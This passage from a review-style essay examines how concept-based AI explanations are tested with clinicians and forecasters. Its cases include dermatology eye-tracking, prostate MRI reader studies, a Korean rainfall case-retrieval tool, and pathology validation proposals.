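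The dermatologists may also have done better simply by following the AI more often. In the eye-tracking cases, they agreed with it 644 times out of 753 without explanations and 658 times with them. The AI's balanced accuracy was 86.5% on the set from which the study images came, higher than the dermatologists' own, so deferring to it slightly more could raise their scores without improving their judgement. One could check this by comparing their diagnoses with and without explanations on the images the AI got wrong. The researchers report no significant difference between the two phases when the AI was wrong, but this seems to refer only to eye movements. At 86.5% accuracy, each dermatologist would have seen only about two wrong answers anyway.

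Eye tracking showed that dermatologists looked more closely when they disagreed with the AI. With explanations, their gaze paused an average of 22.7 times per image when they disagreed and 16.7 times when they agreed. Without explanations, the averages were 19.6 and 14.2. These counts can't show whether looking more closely led to the right answer.

The 2025 system has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, so the named features no longer determine the diagnosis as they did in 2024. The explanations could have helped dermatologists by reminding them what to look for, even if the model's diagnosis depended on something else. Better decisions are therefore not evidence that an explanation accurately describes how the model reached its diagnosis.

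### Radiology and other specialties

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, found six studies that tested concept-based explanations with clinicians and called their results promising. In the largest, with 46 participants at six hospitals, clinicians judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality to be useful in 75% of cases. In another, five gastroenterologists preferred concept-based explanations to gradient-based ones. Both results reflect clinicians' opinions of the explanations.

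The review's most interesting comparison is for prostate MRI. Ten radiologists gave heat maps low ratings for trust and usefulness, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places, and a companion study found that such maps didn't improve lesion detection. A third study gave seven radiologists interactive concept-based explanations, and reported better understanding, more trust and more accurate scores on PI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a prostate lesion looks. The review cites this as evidence that the type of explanation matters. It may, but the concept explanations were also interactive, no single study compared the two types directly, and seven radiologists is a very small sample.

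*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) also reports a significant rise in confidence but not in accuracy, in a study with 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. The system explains a prediction by showing how important each input feature was. The study compared it with no AI at all, so something other than the explanations may have raised confidence.

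Explanations can also reduce users' trust and performance when they don't match how users reach their own decisions. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, found this when testing a model that helps sonographers estimate the age of a fetus and explains its estimates with prototype images instead of named concepts. Named concepts might avoid some of this mismatch because they come from the experts' vocabulary, but that needs testing.

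### Past rainfall cases for Korean forecasters

Kim, Choi and colleagues worked with experts from the Korea Meteorological Administration and the National Institute of Meteorological Sciences to design an interface for their rainfall model. A forecaster chooses a date and then one area of rain on the radar map. The interface finds three past cases with similar activations and displays their radar images. It also lists the five most likely rainfall mechanisms for the chosen area and for each past case, with probabilities from the probes. The team settled on three cases and five mechanisms after interviewing users.

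To keep the search fast, the tool compares only 300 of the layer's more than 1.6 million activation values. It picks those that best distinguish the mechanisms it predicts are most likely for the new case. This cut the search time from 6.8 seconds to 1.5 and hardly changed the precision of the top three results (0.467 versus 0.471). If precision has its usual meaning here, one or two of the three past cases typically share the new case's label.

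In one example, the query was a long east-west band of heavy summer rain. The tool returned other long bands, which the probes linked to stationary fronts and to the edge of the North Pacific High, the pressure system that largely controls where such fronts form over Korea. A forecaster could use cases like these to judge whether the model is treating today's rain as the right kind of event.

The team describes the interface as ready to deploy on the weather agency's internal network. They tested the probes and the search, and checked whether the explanations fit expert knowledge, but they don't report any measured effect on forecasts. They suggest assessing the tool in real operations next.

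In an experiment, forecasters could predict rainfall from the model's output on old radar data, using the interface for only half of the cases. The cases should include some that the model got wrong, especially those with bright-band errors in the radar data. Because the probes misclassify these errors as convection, the interface might make forecasters more confident in heavy rain that isn't there.

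### Testing explanations with pathologists

Experts disagree about how much explanations matter for approval. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that considered performance and generalisability essential for AI biomarkers but only recommended explainability. Innani and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that explanations should support clinical validation but never replace it.

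They separate two properties of an explanation. One is whether the features it highlights actually influence the model's prediction, which researchers can test by altering the image. The other is whether it gives a pathologist a clinically meaningful understanding, which requires pathologists to take part. For this they recommend:

- reader studies in which pathologists rate how well explanations agree with known tissue features;
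- comparisons between the regions a model highlights and those that experts have marked;
- structured checks against established grading systems, such as Gleason for prostate cancer.

For concepts, Innani and colleagues want labels from several pathologists, with a measure of how much the pathologists agree, and tests of whether a concept stays the same across hospitals, scanners and stains. They also call for studies of how pathologists use explanations in diagnostic work. Pathologists often have to leave their slide viewer to see an explanation, so Innani and colleagues recommend building explanations into the viewer.

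The reader studies are worth doing, but they favor explanations that sound right. Readers could give excellent ratings to a system that names a textbook feature it never used and poor ratings to one that correctly reports an unfamiliar feature. The studies of everyday use could address this problem if they compared diagnoses with and without explanations and deliberately included enough wrong predictions.

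They also recommend letting pathologists overrule an AI's grade, with the disagreement recorded and sent for review, which could supply some of that evidence. Comparing those records with the final diagnoses would show how often pathologists overruled a wrong grade and how often they overruled a correct one. A hospital that introduced explanations in some departments before others could see whether either rate changed.
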